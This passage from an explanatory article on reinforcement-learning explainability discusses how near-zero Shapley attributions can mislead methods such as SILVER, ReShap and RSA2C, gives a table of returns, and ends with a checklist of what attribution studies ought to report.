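The first four steps need no training, and the next two need nine runs in total. Switching algorithms comes last because it changes many things at once. If PPO succeeds where A2C failed, the reason could be PPO's clipped objective, its larger batches or its normalised advantages.

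### What goes wrong when other methods use the scores

Some methods calculate further results from attributions, so a misread near-zero score can lead to a wrong rule or a worse policy.

SILVER collects each state's scores into a list, called a Shapley vector. It then uses k-means clustering to divide the vectors into as many groups as there are actions, assuming that each group corresponds to one action. Next, it finds the states whose vectors are about equally far from the centres of two groups and fits a line through those states. This line is the boundary between the two actions.

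Li, Siddique and Cao justify the clustering with the efficiency axiom, under which the scores in a state add up to the action number minus the average action number. If the actions are numbered 0 and 1, the totals for states with different actions differ by 1, which leaves a gap between the groups. An agent that takes the same action everywhere has no such gap because its totals are all zero. Any differences between its score vectors come from sampling noise or from contributions that cancel out.

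K-means will still divide those vectors into two groups, because it returns as many groups as requested whenever there are enough distinct vectors. SILVER could then base its boundary on meaningless differences and produce a rule that sometimes pushes right, even though the agent always pushes left. The gap can also be close to zero for a policy that does change its action. If the scores explain the probability of pushing left, and that probability is 0.51 in some states and 0.49 in others, the totals differ by only 0.02.

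With more actions, the clusters become unreliable even for an agent that uses every action. Ms. Pac-Man's nine actions give 36 pairs of groups, each with its own boundary point, and Road Runner's 18 actions give 153. Qian and Zhao point out that a state can lie near several groups at once, so distance no longer identifies the action. They solved this by labeling each boundary state with the action the agent would take there. This also reveals when an agent uses only one action, because every label is the same.

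ReShap drops the clustering, but its measure of success, the agreement between a copy of the agent and the original, can still be misleading. If an agent always takes the same action, its copy agrees with it in 100% of states by repeating that action. Qian and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative, but an automated benchmark that averaged agreement over all agents would count them as perfect explanations.

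Near-zero scores can do more harm when they affect training. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, present RSA2C, which uses attributions for the critic to decide how much each feature matters to the actor. The actor stores a set of example states and chooses its action mainly according to the examples most similar to the current state. The similarity between states $s$ and $s_j$ is

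$$\kappa(s, s_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s_{j,i})^2\right), \qquad w_i = \max(\phi_i, \varepsilon_0)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature's importance to the critic and $\varepsilon_0$ is a small minimum weight. If two states differ by 1 in a single feature with a weight of 1, their similarity is 0.61. With a weight of 0.01, it is 0.995, and the actor will treat the two states almost identically. A near-zero score for the critic can therefore *cause* the actor to ignore a feature.

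This is risky because a feature can be irrelevant to the predicted return and still determine the right action, as in the noughts-and-crosses position where every square scored zero for the critic. Unless the software normalises the scores, the weights also depend on the reward scale, so multiplying all rewards by 0.01 shrinks every importance a hundredfold and makes all states look more alike. The formula also assumes that importances are never negative, but Shapley values can be, and using them unchanged would give every negative score the minimum weight.

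RSA2C partly protects against these problems. The minimum weight stops any feature from disappearing completely. The critic that supplies the scores does not use the weights, so a wrong score can distort the critic's next estimate only indirectly, by changing which states the actor visits.

The experiments suggest that the weights can help a great deal, but not in every task. Li, Shan and colleagues compared two versions of RSA2C, which fill in absent features by the marginal and the conditional method, with versions that had equal weights or no SHAP scores at all. These are average returns over ten seeds:

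| Task | Marginal scores | Conditional scores | Equal weights | No SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (3 features) | −140 | −142 | −693 | −719 |
| BipedalWalker | 279 | 276 | 265 | 264 |
| Ant (105 features) | 962 | 971 | 957 | 954 |

On Pendulum, the method succeeded only with the learned weights. On Ant, the gain was under 2%, and an older kernel method without SHAP scores reached 965. The researchers attribute the small gain to the limits of kernel methods in tasks with many features.

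BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, is the most relevant case for near-zero scores. With the marginal method, most features scored close to zero, apart from a few such as the robot's velocity and joint speeds. With the conditional method, the scores covered a wider range, and features that had scored near zero, such as the hips, knees, body angle and leg contacts, had clear scores. The two versions earned almost the same return, so this difference in scores mattered little to how well the robot walked. However, the scores came from separately trained critics, so the filling-in method may not be the only reason they differed.

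None of these experiments tested what happens when a score is wrongly near zero. A direct test would hold one feature's weight at the minimum throughout training, repeat this for each feature, and compare the drops in return with the scores RSA2C normally assigns. A large drop for a low-scoring feature would show that the critic's scores are not a safe guide for the actor.

### What a report should state

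Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses feature attributions. It covers the explained output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, how the method handles absent features, the sampling design, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error and random seeds, a sanity check, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. They also ask whether a chart shows signed, absolute or normalised scores.

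*Near-Zero Attributions for the Actions of Policy-Gradient Agents: Finding the Cause* recommends several checks before reporting that two explainers disagree. The first is to confirm that both explain the same output and use the same features. The next is to compare how they handle absent features and which baselines they use, and the last is to measure each one's error against a run with a larger computing budget. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

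A comparison of reinforcement-learning agents needs some further information:

- the number of seeds, including failed runs, and each agent's return in the original rewards
- the software version and the settings for reward scaling or clipping, advantage normalisation and the entropy bonus
- which agents' recordings supplied the explained states and the background data
- the share of states in which each agent took each action
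- the range and standard deviation of every explained output, with constant outputs marked as undefined
- the scores before and after rescaling, with the units of the unscaled ones

A study with one agent per algorithm should limit its conclusion to those agents, for example that its A2C agent had near-zero attributions and its PPO agent did not. A conclusion about A2C and PPO in general requires several seeds of each, comparable returns, and a difference between the algorithms that exceeds the variation among seeds of the same algorithm.
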